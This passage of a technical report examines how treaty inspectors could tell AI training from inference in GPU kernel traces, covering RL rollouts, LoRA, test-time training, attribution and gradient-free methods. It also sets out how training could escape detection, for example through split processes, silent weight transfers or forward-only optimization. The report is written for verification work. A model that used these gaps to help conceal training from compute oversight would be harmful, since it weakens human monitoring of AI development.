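operations, where q is the number of tokens in the chunk and k the number of prompt tokens up to its end. Four chunks of 2,048 tokens need 34, 103, 172 and 241 billion operations, a ratio of 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. They add up to 550 billion, the same as for the whole prompt at once. The projections do equal work in every chunk.

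A chunked prompt therefore leaves a recognizable series of passes in which the GEMMs stay the same and attention gets longer. From the second chunk onwards, attention also has more keys than queries, because the new tokens attend to cached ones. Ordinary training on whole sequences has equal numbers of both. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) write in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* that training usually doesn't use chunked prefill, but that it often splits long sequences across several GPUs, which can also produce partial attention calculations.

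Mixed batches make prefill and decode harder to separate. Suppose a server processes at most 2,048 tokens per step and 63 users are waiting for their next token. It fills the remaining 1,985 places with part of a new prompt. The gate projection then has 2,048 rows and performs about 1,250 operations per byte, far above the H100's balance point. An inspector who classified steps by their projections would label this one prefill, even though it also produced a token for each of the 63 users. Only attention still has the low intensity of decode, and a kernel that handles both kinds of request together may obscure this difference.

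Chunking also makes such steps more common. AMD's estimate that about one step in 29 contains a prefill assumes that each prompt fits into a single chunk. If each prompt takes four chunks, the proportion rises to about one in seven.

Batches that mix prefill and decode make it easier to tell serving from training. A training batch may contain texts of very different lengths, but it would not normally contain 63 sequences with one query token each and thousands of cached keys. A server that runs only prefill is hard to distinguish from training.

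### Jobs that consist only of prefill

Some inference jobs never generate text, so the best evidence of serving is missing from their traces.

An embedding job turns each document into a vector for search. It takes the final vector at one position, or an average over all positions, and doesn't need token scores. A reranking job gives the model a search query and a document and computes how well they match, often as a single number. Scoring measures the probability of existing text, for example to compare the four answers to a multiple-choice question. In distillation, a teacher model computes probabilities for text that a student model will learn from.

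| Job | Positions with token scores | Sampling | Needs a KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training forward pass | All | No | No |
| Ordinary prefill | Last | Yes | Yes |
| Prefill with prompt log-probabilities | All | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding | None | No | No |
| Reranking | None or last | No | No |
| Scoring | All, or those of the answer | No | No |
| Distillation teacher | All, or those of the answer | No | No |

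These jobs may still write to a cache if they run in general serving software, particularly when many requests share a long opening that the server can reuse. Those writes would show that the job is serving. If the jobs run in a simple PyTorch script, an inspector may find no positive sign of inference.

Embedding is the easiest of them to distinguish from training a language model because it skips the output projection. But many embedding models are trained without token scores, on a loss that compares vectors, so the missing projection only helps if the inspector knows which kind of training to look for. Scoring is harder to distinguish because it runs the same operations as the training forward pass through the log-probabilities.

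The distillation teacher is the most awkward case for a treaty. Its GPU computes no gradients and changes no weights, so its trace looks like inference, but its output is used directly to train another model. If teacher and student run on separate machines, only the student's machine will show a backward pass. The practice seems to be spreading. VESSL AI's *How open models actually learn new abilities in 2026* reports that a growing share of leading open-model developers train several specialist models and then distill their abilities into one student, though this is a company blog post and so fairly weak evidence.

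### Giving training and serving the same forward kernels

Reinforcement learning developers have a strong reason to remove the remaining differences between the two forward passes. During training, serving software generates text (rollouts), and a training program then recomputes each token's probability before updating the weights. The two probabilities should be equal, but they usually differ slightly, and the error can grow until training collapses.

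The same prompt can get slightly different scores when the server is busier, because GPU kernels divide long sums differently depending on the batch size, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The company asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

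A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each token in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention all need changes to do this. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for every shape, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. For decode attention, it fixed the size of each piece of the cache instead of the number of pieces, so 1,000 cached tokens split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels, compared with 26 seconds without them. Users can now turn on such kernels in vLLM with one environment variable, according to vLLM's *batch invariance*.

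Batch invariance makes a server's results consistent across batch sizes, but the trainer's results also have to match them. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams (TorchTitan is a PyTorch training framework) checked every kernel call in the forward pass, imported vLLM's kernels into the trainer, and wrote backward passes for them. The trainer's and server's probabilities then agreed exactly in a reinforcement learning run on a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model. The run earned a higher reward but was 2.4 times slower. The imported kernels included vLLM's fused normalization and feed-forward operations, so an inspector would find kernel names in this trainer that elsewhere suggest serving. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that the trainer and generator now share compiled code, so automatically generated kernel names may also match.

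*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, a system that builds the rollout engine from the trainer's model code and kernels. It avoids FlashInfer, for instance, because training programs can't use it. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, training with ordinary vLLM rollouts began to degrade after step 280 and its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run reached 0.753.

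Jiang's IsoExec uses a written contract that specifies an implementation for each part of the model in each situation. One entry assigns the same kernel to the trainer's forward pass, prefill and decode. The contract also covers linear attention, which normally uses a different algorithm in decode than in training and prefill. IsoExec's replacement works for all three, but it took 1.43 times as long per layer in training, 1.67 times in prefill and 1.38 times in decode. Over 50 steps, Jiang saw no meaningful improvement in reward.

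Zhu and colleagues instead try to make the order of addition irrelevant. Their system, Unimatch, converts some partial results to integers, which give the same sum in any order. Elsewhere, it has each GPU compute complete outputs, which leaves no partial sums to add. Over 300 steps and 16.6 billion generated tokens, vLLM and the training program Megatron computed identical probabilities even though they divided the model among GPUs differently.

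| System | Time compared with the ordinary version | What was timed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant vLLM | 1.6 times | Serving | Thinking Machines |
| vLLM with TorchTitan | 2.4 times | Reinforcement learning | vLLM |
| VeXact | 7.3–10.9 times | Reinforcement learning step | Zhu and colleagues |
| IsoExec | 1.25 times | Reinforcement learning step | Jiang |
| Unimatch | 0.98–1.04 times | Reinforcement learning step | Zhu and colleagues |

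The models and machines differ, so the table gives only a rough ranking, but it suggests that exact agreement no longer has to add much overhead. Zhu and colleagues write that most production systems still accept the mismatch and correct for it in the training algorithm, and that developers have used exact systems mainly for debugging because of their overhead. If Unimatch is as fast on other models, overhead will largely stop being a reason to limit exact systems to debugging.

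The trainer and server can produce identical probabilities and still have different traces. Unimatch lets each keep its own batch sizes and way of dividing the work, so their kernel sequences can differ. In the feed-forward block, Unimatch also replaces the usual all-reduce with matrix kernels that send finished results directly to other GPUs while they are still computing. An inspector who expected two all-reduces per layer would count too few in both workloads.

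In all of these systems, the backward pass distinguishes training from serving. The TorchTitan team had to add gradient code for every kernel it imported, and the trainer in Unimatch still runs FlashAttention's ordinary backward kernel. As training and serving come to share more forward kernels, an inspector will have to rely more on backward kernels and less on which library a forward kernel came from.

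## Jobs that run both training and serving kernels

Some jobs produce signatures of both training and serving. In reinforcement learning, a model generates text and then trains on it. Fine-tuning with small adapters can share a GPU with a server, and some models update their weights while they answer. Researchers also sometimes compute gradients without training anything. An inspector could read a trace from one of these jobs correctly and still not know whether to call the job training, because the answer depends on how a rule defines training.

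### One iteration of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a batch of tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes each iteration as a mixture of decode, prefill and training.

The iteration begins with rollouts. A serving engine generates, for example, 8 answers to each of 128 maths problems, 1,024 in total, using the same paged attention, cache writes and sampling as any other server.

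Scoring comes next. A program on the CPU can check a maths answer or run generated code, which leaves no GPU kernels. A reward model, trained to grade answers, needs one forward pass per answer, and a judge model that writes out its verdict also decodes. GRPO, a common training method, then turns each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same problem, and ε prevents division by zero. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are about 1, −1, −1 and 1. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) notes that if all the answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

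The trainer then recomputes the log-probability of every rollout token. Ascend's *Profiling Data Collection Guide*, written for Huawei's chips, describes this stage as repeated forward passes with gradient recording off. Some jobs skip this stage. verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, can reuse the log-probabilities from the serving engine. *OriGent* (2026), which trains a model for hardware engineering, takes them from the update's forward pass.

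The update runs forward and backward passes over the rollouts. For a token with probability p and advantage A, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is A · (p − 1), provided the weights haven't changed since the rollout. This is the cross-entropy gradient from pre-training multiplied by the advantage, so the layers below need no special backward kernels. The optimizer then updates the weights, and the job sends them to the serving engine.

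The last column below gives the average seconds per iteration that Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on maths problems using 32 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs.

| Stage | Signature in a trace | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Cache writes, decode attention, sampling | 133.6 |
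| Scoring | None, or another model's prefill or decode | Not listed |
| Log-probabilities | Forward passes with scores at every position | 17.9 |
| Update | Backward attention, weight gradients, optimizer kernels | 31.4 |
| Weight transfer and preparation | Copies or broadcasts of a whole model | 2.1 |

### How much of the time looks like training

Rollouts took 72% of the iteration in this test, and the update took 17%. A ten-second recording taken at a random moment would overlap the update about 22% of the time. The other recordings would contain decode, a forward pass that resembles prefill, or a weight transfer. In the notation used earlier, *a* for backward kernels is therefore at most about 0.22 in this job, compared with nearly 1 in pre-training.

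The share of time spent on rollouts depends heavily on answer length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a maths model with a 16,000-token answer limit, and more than 95% with limits of 32,000 or above. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with shorter answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. In *RollPacker* (2025), a task with a judge model spent 71% of its time on rollouts, 7% on scoring and 22% on training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) is an outlier, finding that a training step usually takes about as long as its rollout.

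Long tasks can put hours between updates. *OriGent* took 368.6 hours for 51 updates on 64 H100s, or about 7.2 hours each. Rollouts, including running and checking the model's work, took 85.0% of the time, and training took 12.4%, or about 54 minutes per update. If the updates were evenly spaced, even an hour-long recording would miss the training stage about three times in four. An inspector would need to record for most of a working day to be sure of catching an optimizer step.

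### One pool of GPUs or two

When the stages take turns on one pool of GPUs, every GPU eventually runs a backward pass. In the main example in *CTRL* (2026), training took 39% of each step and switching between the training and serving programs took 5%. Across the tests, switching took between 1% and 21% of a step. Memory use also alternates, because the serving engine releases its KV cache while the trainer runs. *CTRL* proposes running both programs on the same GPU at once, which would interleave their kernels.

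Number formats can help an inspector distinguish the two stages. Xi and colleagues report that developers widely use 8-bit numbers for rollouts and 16-bit numbers for training. A GPU that alternates between 8-bit multiplications with a KV cache and 16-bit multiplications with a backward pass is probably doing reinforcement learning. The team's own system uses the same 8-bit format for both stages to avoid a mismatch in probabilities, and if others adopt this, number formats will no longer distinguish the stages.

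The PyTorch profiler records one process at a time, and verl usually runs rollouts and training in separate processes, so "no single trace file covers a whole RL step". In the trainer's file, the time spent on rollouts appears as idle time. An inspector should ask for the files of every process that used the GPU and line them up by timestamp. VeRL-Omni, a related framework for image generators, is easier to inspect because rollouts normally share a process with training. In a file without operator names, the log-probability stage looks just like the forward pass of the update.

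Many developers instead use separate GPU pools for training and generation. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) split 512 H200s evenly between training and rollouts and made about 1,000 updates in five days, or one every seven minutes. *OrchestrRL* (2026) studied a job with 32 GPUs for training and 40 for generation. In a test in *PEARL* (2026), the rollout stage had four times as many GPUs as training and still accounted for 81.8% of the running time. An inspector would never see gradient computation on those rollout GPUs, which made up four-fifths of the job's total.

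The timing of rollouts may still distinguish these GPUs from those running an ordinary service. If training has to wait for the whole batch, the engine receives no new requests as answers finish. The decode batch shrinks until only the longest answers remain, and *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish then sat idle for about 76% of the rollout stage. A busy public server would replace finished requests with new ones. But the batch also shrinks this way in an ordinary batch job, such as a benchmark run, and asynchronous training largely removes the pattern. *Miles v0.1* (2026), for example, offers a mode in which the engines keep generating while the trainer runs.

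Rollouts and customer requests can also share software or hardware. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one inference library that handles both, and *ROSE* (2026) runs rollouts on serving GPUs. An inspector of such GPUs can't tell from decode kernels alone whether the output goes to a customer or a trainer.

### New weights arriving at the generator

The best evidence that a generating GPU is part of a reinforcement learning job is that its weights keep changing. It receives new weights after every training update or every few updates, whereas an ordinary server loads its weights when it starts and perhaps again when the developer releases a new version.

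In asynchronous training, the engine usually pauses its unfinished requests, receives the new weights, discards the outdated KV cache, recomputes it and resumes (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *Native RL APIs in vLLM*). In a trace of the running example, decode would stop, broadcasts totaling about 16 GB would arrive, and a burst of prefill over half-finished answers would follow. Few other jobs would repeat this sequence every few minutes. If users choose to keep the old cache, the burst of prefill doesn't occur.

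The broadcast is easy to see because it runs NCCL kernels on the receiving GPU. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* lists several alternatives, including shared memory for two programs on one GPU and patches that contain only some of the weights. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses RDMA to write directly into the memory of the generating GPUs, and reports that the inference nodes "remain unaware of the transfer". The receiving GPU then runs no communication kernel, although a pause or a recomputed cache could still reveal the update.

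The sending GPUs have more activity to inspect than the receiving ones. Licker and colleagues profiled one of 256 training GPUs during the transfer of a trillion-parameter model to 128 inference GPUs. The transfer took 1.23 seconds on that GPU and included 974 calls that assembled full weights from their shards and 647 that converted weights to a lower-precision format. In ordinary sharded training, a forward or backward computation soon follows each gathering of weights, so gathering weights, converting them and sending them away instead suggests that another machine is running the model.

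Weight transfer time varies too much to be a signature. In *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), LMSYS cut the transfer for the trillion-weight Kimi K2 from 53 seconds to 7.2, and vLLM (2026) reports 7.53 seconds for the same model on a different arrangement of machines. *What Broke & Why* measured 0.019 seconds for a 27 GB model over fast links, less than 0.2% of its step. In *WeightBridge*, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) found that weight transfers left GPUs in one production job idle for up to 27% of the time.

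### Low-rank adapter tuning

With LoRA, a projection with inputs X and frozen weights W has the output

Y = XW + s · (XA)B

where A and B are the trained matrices and s is a constant. If W has m rows and n columns, A is m × r and B is r × n, and the rank r is small. The gate projection of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 × 14,336 = 58,720,256 weights. At rank 16, the two adapter matrices have

16 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 294,912

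weights, about 0.5% as many. With adapters on all seven projections in all 32 layers, the job trains 42 million weights.

The backward pass first computes dZ, the gradient that reaches the narrow middle of the adapter, and then the rest:

dZ = s · dY · Bᵀ

dA = Xᵀ · dZ

dB = s · (XA)ᵀ · dY

dX = dY · Wᵀ + dZ · Aᵀ

The product Xᵀ · dY, which would be the gradient of W, has gone, but the large product dY · Wᵀ remains. As *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) notes, freezing W removes its gradient and its optimizer state but leaves its multiplications in both passes. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, the multiplications are:

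| Multiplication | M | N | K | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, XW | 8,192 | 14,336 | 4,096 | 962 billion |
| Forward, XA | 8,192 | 16 | 4,096 | 1.1 billion |
| Forward, (XA)B | 8,192 | 14,336 | 16 | 3.8 billion |
| Backward, dY · Wᵀ | 8,192 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 962 billion |
| Backward, dY · Bᵀ | 8,192 | 16 | 14,336 | 3.8 billion |
| Backward, dZ · Aᵀ | 8,192 | 4,096 | 16 | 1.1 billion |
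| Gradient of A | 4,096 | 16 | 8,192 | 1.1 billion |
| Gradient of B | 16 | 14,336 | 8,192 | 3.8 billion |

An inspector who filtered the trace for large GEMMs would find only XW and dY · Wᵀ. Both have shapes that also occur in prefill, where dY · Wᵀ matches the down projection. Training shows up in the two narrow gradient GEMMs, whose inner dimension is the number of tokens, and in the backward attention kernels, which still run under LoRA wherever gradients have to reach an earlier adapter. If the developer puts adapters only in the last few layers, the backward pass stops there and the other layers run forward only.

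The narrow multiplications take a long time for the number of operations they perform. XA performs about 16 operations per byte, far below the H100's balance point, because the GPU has to read all of X to produce 16 numbers per token. *LoRAFusion* (2025) attributes LoRA's overhead mainly to such repeated reading. Its kernels combine the narrow multiplications with neighbouring work, so the operations in the table may not appear as separate events.

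The optimizer step and the exchange of gradients between GPUs both shrink when fewer weights are trained. With 42 million trained weights and 30 bytes of memory traffic per weight, a fused AdamW step takes at least 0.38 milliseconds on one H100. If the job used several GPUs, they would have to combine 84 MB of gradients, compared with 16 GB when every weight is trained, and 84 MB is small enough to be mistaken for activations in a serving job.

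### Serving many adapters

A company can serve hundreds of customized models by keeping one copy of W in memory and one small adapter for each customer. Every request in a batch can share the multiplication by W, but requests with different adapters can't share an ordinary GEMM for the adapter part (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). *EdgeLoRA* (2025) sorts the requests by adapter, gathers each group, multiplies it by its adapter's A and B, and scatters the results back to their places in the batch.

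The trace of such a server therefore contains narrow multiplications like XA and (XA)B, together with gathering and scattering. The inner dimension of these multiplications is always the model's width or the rank, whereas for the gradients of A and B it is the number of tokens. A server also runs no backward attention or optimizer. Kernels that handle several adapters at once aren't enough to identify a server, because *LoRAFusion* trains several adapters in one batch in much the same way.

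A server with only one adapter can add it to W in advance and then run as if the adapter didn't exist. An inspector who checked only the size of the result would mistake this merge for training, because the product AB has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, the same as a full weight gradient. The merge can be recognized by its inner size, which is only 16.

An inspector could also miss fine-tuning that runs inside a server. *DeltaServe* (2026) adds fine-tuning examples to the server's batches as requests that need only prefill and return no output to users. The backward pass runs in a separate process on the GPU. A profiler attached to the serving process would record prefill, decode and several adapters, all of which are normal on a multi-adapter server. The inspector would have to profile the second process to find the gradients.

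### Models that learn while they answer

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights during inference, usually to help it use a long prompt. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) trains on the prompt by predicting each next token, which compresses the text into its weights. This made it 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100 with a 128,000-token context. Because the model trains on the prompt and then generates normally, the trace of a single request contains both gradient kernels and sampling.

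*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that updating every weight once this way over a prompt of T tokens takes as much compute as generating about 1.2 × T tokens. The update also changes the keys and values, so the server has to rebuild the KV cache. The paper's method trains only the query projections, which leaves the cache valid. In Llama 3 8B, the weight gradients would be 4,096 × 4,096, the same size as the matrices that the compression method GPTQ produces. The inspector would need the attention gradients or an optimizer step to tell them apart. The trace would also contain a backward pass through attention that reads its keys and values from a cache, which doesn't occur in ordinary training or ordinary serving.

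Other versions have no separate backward pass. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a direct formula to compute its update from activations saved during prefill, then applies the update before decode begins. If the updated matrix has the shape of a down projection, the formula could require summing over tokens to produce a 14,336 × 4,096 matrix, which is the shape of a weight gradient even though the job never calls autograd. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) also has a direct formula, which gives the result of a whole chunk of token-by-token updates at once.

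Linear attention is hard to classify as training or serving because its state update, S ← S + kᵀ · v, is also a step of gradient descent. The loss L = −(k · S) · vᵀ is low when the state returns something close to the value v for the key k. The gradient of this loss with respect to S is −kᵀ · v, so one step with a learning rate of 1 gives exactly the update above. The kernel is the same whether a developer calls S a cache or a set of weights, so a trace cannot show which description is right.

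### Gradients without a weight update

Attribution methods use gradients to explain a model's output. One kind estimates which words of a prompt mattered. It runs the model forward, picks the score of one output token and runs a backward pass from that score to the vectors of the input tokens. The dot product of each vector and its gradient gives a rough measure of that token's influence. If a token's vector is (3, 1) and its gradient is (0.2, −0.5), the result is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

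This requires the input gradients dX in every layer but no weight gradients. The trace of a carefully written program would therefore contain backward attention and dY · Wᵀ, but no sums over tokens that produce a weight-sized matrix. If the developer calls PyTorch's ordinary backward function without freezing the weights, autograd also computes and stores all the weight gradients. The trace then matches training up to the point where the optimizer step would begin.

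A second kind of attribution asks which training texts influenced an answer, and it needs the weight gradients. One small training step on text 1 lowers the loss on text 2 by approximately

η · (g₁ · g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to all the weights. With only two weights and gradients of (0.3, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), the dot product is 0.02, so text 1 would help slightly with text 2. The program computes what training would do without doing it. Its trace contains complete backward passes, followed by multiplications and sums over the gradients.

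Attribution differs from training only in lacking an optimizer step. Because gradient accumulation can also put many backward passes before one step, an inspector should keep recording until the run of backward passes ends. In ordinary training, gradient clipping and an optimizer step follow almost immediately, whereas an attribution program moves on to the next text with the same weights.

### What a rule would have to define

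A rule could apply to any computation of gradients, to any update of weights, or only to updates that use more than some amount of computing. The same trace can fall on different sides of these three definitions:

| Work on the GPU | Any gradient | Any weight update | Above a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, trainer | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether rollouts count |
| Reinforcement learning, separate generator | No | Only if receiving weights counts | Depends on whether rollouts count |
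| LoRA tuning | Yes | Yes, if adapters count as weights | Depends on the number of tokens |
| Serving many adapters | No | No, unless the server merges one | No |
| Test-time training with a backward pass | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether requests add up |
| Test-time training by direct formula | Disputable | Yes, if the updated state counts as weights | Depends on whether requests add up |
| Attribution | Yes | No | No |

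A ban on computing gradients would be the easiest rule to check, since one backward attention kernel would show a breach. But it would also prohibit attribution, which safety researchers may want to do on finished models, and it would miss the generators in reinforcement learning unless it covered whole jobs. A ban on weight updates would allow attribution, but it would need an exception for loading and copying weights, because every server does this at least once.

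A compute threshold allows small jobs, but whether a job falls below it can depend on whether rollouts count. *OriGent* reports that its training stage ran at a median of 23.7% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate. On 64 H100s for 12.4% of 368.6 hours, that comes to roughly 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, well below the 10²² at which the Scher draft begins to require approval. If rollouts also counted, an average of about 11% of the peak rate during them would push the total past 10²². Decode often runs below that rate, and part of the rollout time was spent waiting for other programs, so the total could fall on either side of the threshold. An inspector could calculate the rollout operations from a kernel trace with shapes, but the treaty would have to specify whether to include them.

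LoRA trains about 0.5% as many weights as full training but needs about two-thirds of the computing per token. A limit on operations would therefore treat the two almost alike, unlike a limit on trained weights. Leaving attention aside, Llama 3 8B would reach 10²² operations after about 220 billion tokens of full training or 330 billion tokens of LoRA tuning.

A limit on training compute is hard to apply to test-time training because each update is tiny and there may be a great many of them. One full update of Llama 3 8B on a 100,000-token prompt takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, including attention, so a popular service would pass 10²² operations after about 730,000 such requests. If the server discards the new weights after each answer, no model receives more than one request's worth of training, and a limit per model would never apply. If the server keeps them, the requests add up to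 one long training run. Kernel names are the same in both cases, so the inspector would have to check whether the next request starts from the original weights.

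## Whether missing training kernels show that no training took place

Backward or optimizer kernels in a trace are good evidence of training. An inspector who checks permitted inference will more often see a trace with neither, and will want to conclude that the GPUs were not training. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Training at scale needs gradients.
2. Gradients need backward kernels, and weight updates need optimizer kernels.
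3. An inspector can recognize these kernels in a trace.
4. The trace covers all the relevant GPUs and times.

If all four premises are true, a trace without these kernels shows that no training took place. But each premise has exceptions, and some matter much more to a treaty than others.

### Estimating a gradient from forward passes

Zeroth-order optimization trains a model using only values of the loss. The program picks a random direction u, which has one random number for each weight. It moves the weights a small distance ε along u, then the same distance the opposite way, and runs a forward pass each time. If L is the loss and w the weights, the estimated gradient is

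ĝ = u · (L(w + εu) − L(w − εu)) / (2ε)

The fraction is the slope of the loss along u. Suppose a model has two weights and its true gradient is (0.3, −0.1). For u = (1, 1), the slope is 0.2 and the estimate is (0.2, 0.2), which has the wrong sign for the second weight. For u = (1, −1), the slope is 0.4 and the estimate is (0.4, −0.4). Each estimate is poor, but their average is the true gradient, (0.3, −0.1).

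The method needs only two loss values, so no backward kernel runs and the GPU can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) applied the idea to language models under the name MeZO, and fine-tuned models of up to 66 billion weights with the memory that inference needs. MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning. Even with batches of equal size, that would be about 21 times as many operations, since two forward passes take two-thirds as many operations as one forward and one backward pass.

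A single step has since become almost as fast as inference. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, note that a typical MeZO-style step rewrites all the weights four times: twice to perturb them, once to restore them and once to update them. Their version avoids most of this writing. On a model with 14 billion weights, a complete step took 92.99 milliseconds, compared with 91.93 milliseconds for the same inference work without training.

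### Evolution strategies for fine-tuning

Evolution strategies work in a similar way but test a whole population of perturbed models before each update. If εₙ is the noise added to model n, Zₙ its normalized reward, N the population size and α the learning rate, the update is

w ← w + (α / N) · Σₙ Zₙ · εₙ

Models that scored well pull the weights towards their own noise, and models that scored badly push the weights away.

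Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to every weight of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using a population of only 30. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a given value. They compared the results with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Accuracy in per cent was:

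| Model | Before | PPO | Better of two GRPO settings | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Countdown is a narrow puzzle, but *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also finds that evolution strategies can match GRPO's accuracy. It cites evidence that they make small models forget more of what they learned earlier, though *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions whether that forgetting is inevitable. The second paper also finds that larger pretrained models need smaller populations, so this kind of tuning may get easier as models grow.

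These methods contradict the premise about backward kernels more than the one about gradients. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions and with small enough noise, the evolution-strategy update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows. The job still follows a gradient, but it uses inference kernels to estimate it.

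Such a job can still leave signs of training. Qiu and colleagues' program adds noise to the weights layer by layer, generates answers, and subtracts the same noise. At the end, it regenerates all the noise to compute the update. With a population of 30, that makes 90 passes over the weights per update. For Llama 3.1 8B, each pass reads 16 GB and writes it back, which takes at least 10 milliseconds on an H100. Ordinary serving doesn't require generating random arrays in the shape of the weight matrices or repeatedly rewriting those matrices.

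Sarkar and colleagues make each perturbation the product of two narrow matrices, as in LoRA, and reach up to 91% of the speed of pure batch inference. Their update is an ordinary matrix multiplication whose inner size equals the number of perturbations. One of their tests ran 8,192 generations in parallel. With 8,192 different perturbations, the update for the gate projection of Llama 3 8B would have outer sizes of 4,096 and 14,336 and an inner size of 8,192. The weight-gradient multiplication for the 8,192-token batch in the running example has the same dimensions. An inspector who searched for weight-shaped results would find this update, even though the job runs no backward pass.

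The runs reported so far are small by the standards of the Scher draft. Sarkar and colleagues tuned a 14-billion-weight model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours and a 7-billion-weight model on 128 GPUs for up to 24 hours. If every GPU in the 128-GPU job had run at an H100's peak rate for the full 24 hours, the job would have used 1.1 × 10²² operations, just above the level at which the draft begins to require approval. Real jobs run well below peak, so this one probably stayed below that level.

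### Whether gradient-free pretraining competes

Gradient-free methods are far behind gradient-based ones for pretraining. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 355 million weights from scratch using a MeZO-style method. Its loss stalled near 8.5, while AdamW got below 3.0 in the same number of steps. Since the loss is the average of −log p, the MeZO-style model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 4,900, compared with about 1 in 20 for the AdamW model.

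Ma and colleagues trace the failure to the number of weights, d. A single estimate always points along its random direction, so its expected cosine similarity to the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for a perpendicular one) has a size of about

√(2 / (πd))

For a LoRA adapter with 790,000 weights this is 0.0009, for their full model it is 0.00004, and for Llama 3 8B it would be 0.000009. Averaging over many directions helps, but *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) shows that the computing per update then grows with the square of the model's size. A model twice as large needs twice as many directions for the same relative precision, and each forward pass takes twice as much computing. The paper's main comparison used models with 8.44 million weights. Llama 3 8B has about 950 times as many, so by this rule an equally precise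 update would take about 900,000 times as much computing.

Their remedy is to split the model into experts that train separately, each on its own loss. With about 150 GPU-hours of compute, two experts reached a loss of 1.76 per byte of text, compared with 2.00–2.11 for undivided models trained by the same basic method. This improvement was at a scale about a thousand times smaller than the running example.

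Some results look better for gradient-free pretraining. Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, report that recurrent networks converged at least as fast as with backpropagation, and up to 19 times faster. *EA4LLM* (2025) reports using evolution strategies to train all of a language model's weights from pretraining onwards. Sarkar and colleagues trained a six-layer model that reached 3.40 bits per byte, while a transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation reached 3.58. But their largest run needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as that baseline, and the baseline used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

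In *Position*, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue that zeroth-order methods are "underexplored, not underpowered". They accept that the error grows with the number of weights and that training from scratch has mostly involved small networks, but they expect searching in a smaller subspace to bring progress. That seems more promising for fine-tuning than for pretraining. *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* (2025) finds that pretraining gradients spread their information over many directions, so a search restricted to a few may lose some of it.

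Large-scale pretraining therefore needs backpropagation with current methods, though this could change. Fine-tuning can already be done without it, since evolution strategies compete with reinforcement learning on some tasks.

### Kernels without telling names

Some training computes weight updates without PyTorch's autograd. In *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (Patil, Dennis and colleagues, 2026), the program runs a normal forward pass and computes the error in the token scores. It multiplies this error by the output projection's weights and corrects for the final normalization. It uses the result as an approximate gradient for the last few layers, as if the layers in between passed their inputs on unchanged. In the last quarter of layers in six public models, the approximation had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.59 with the true gradient.

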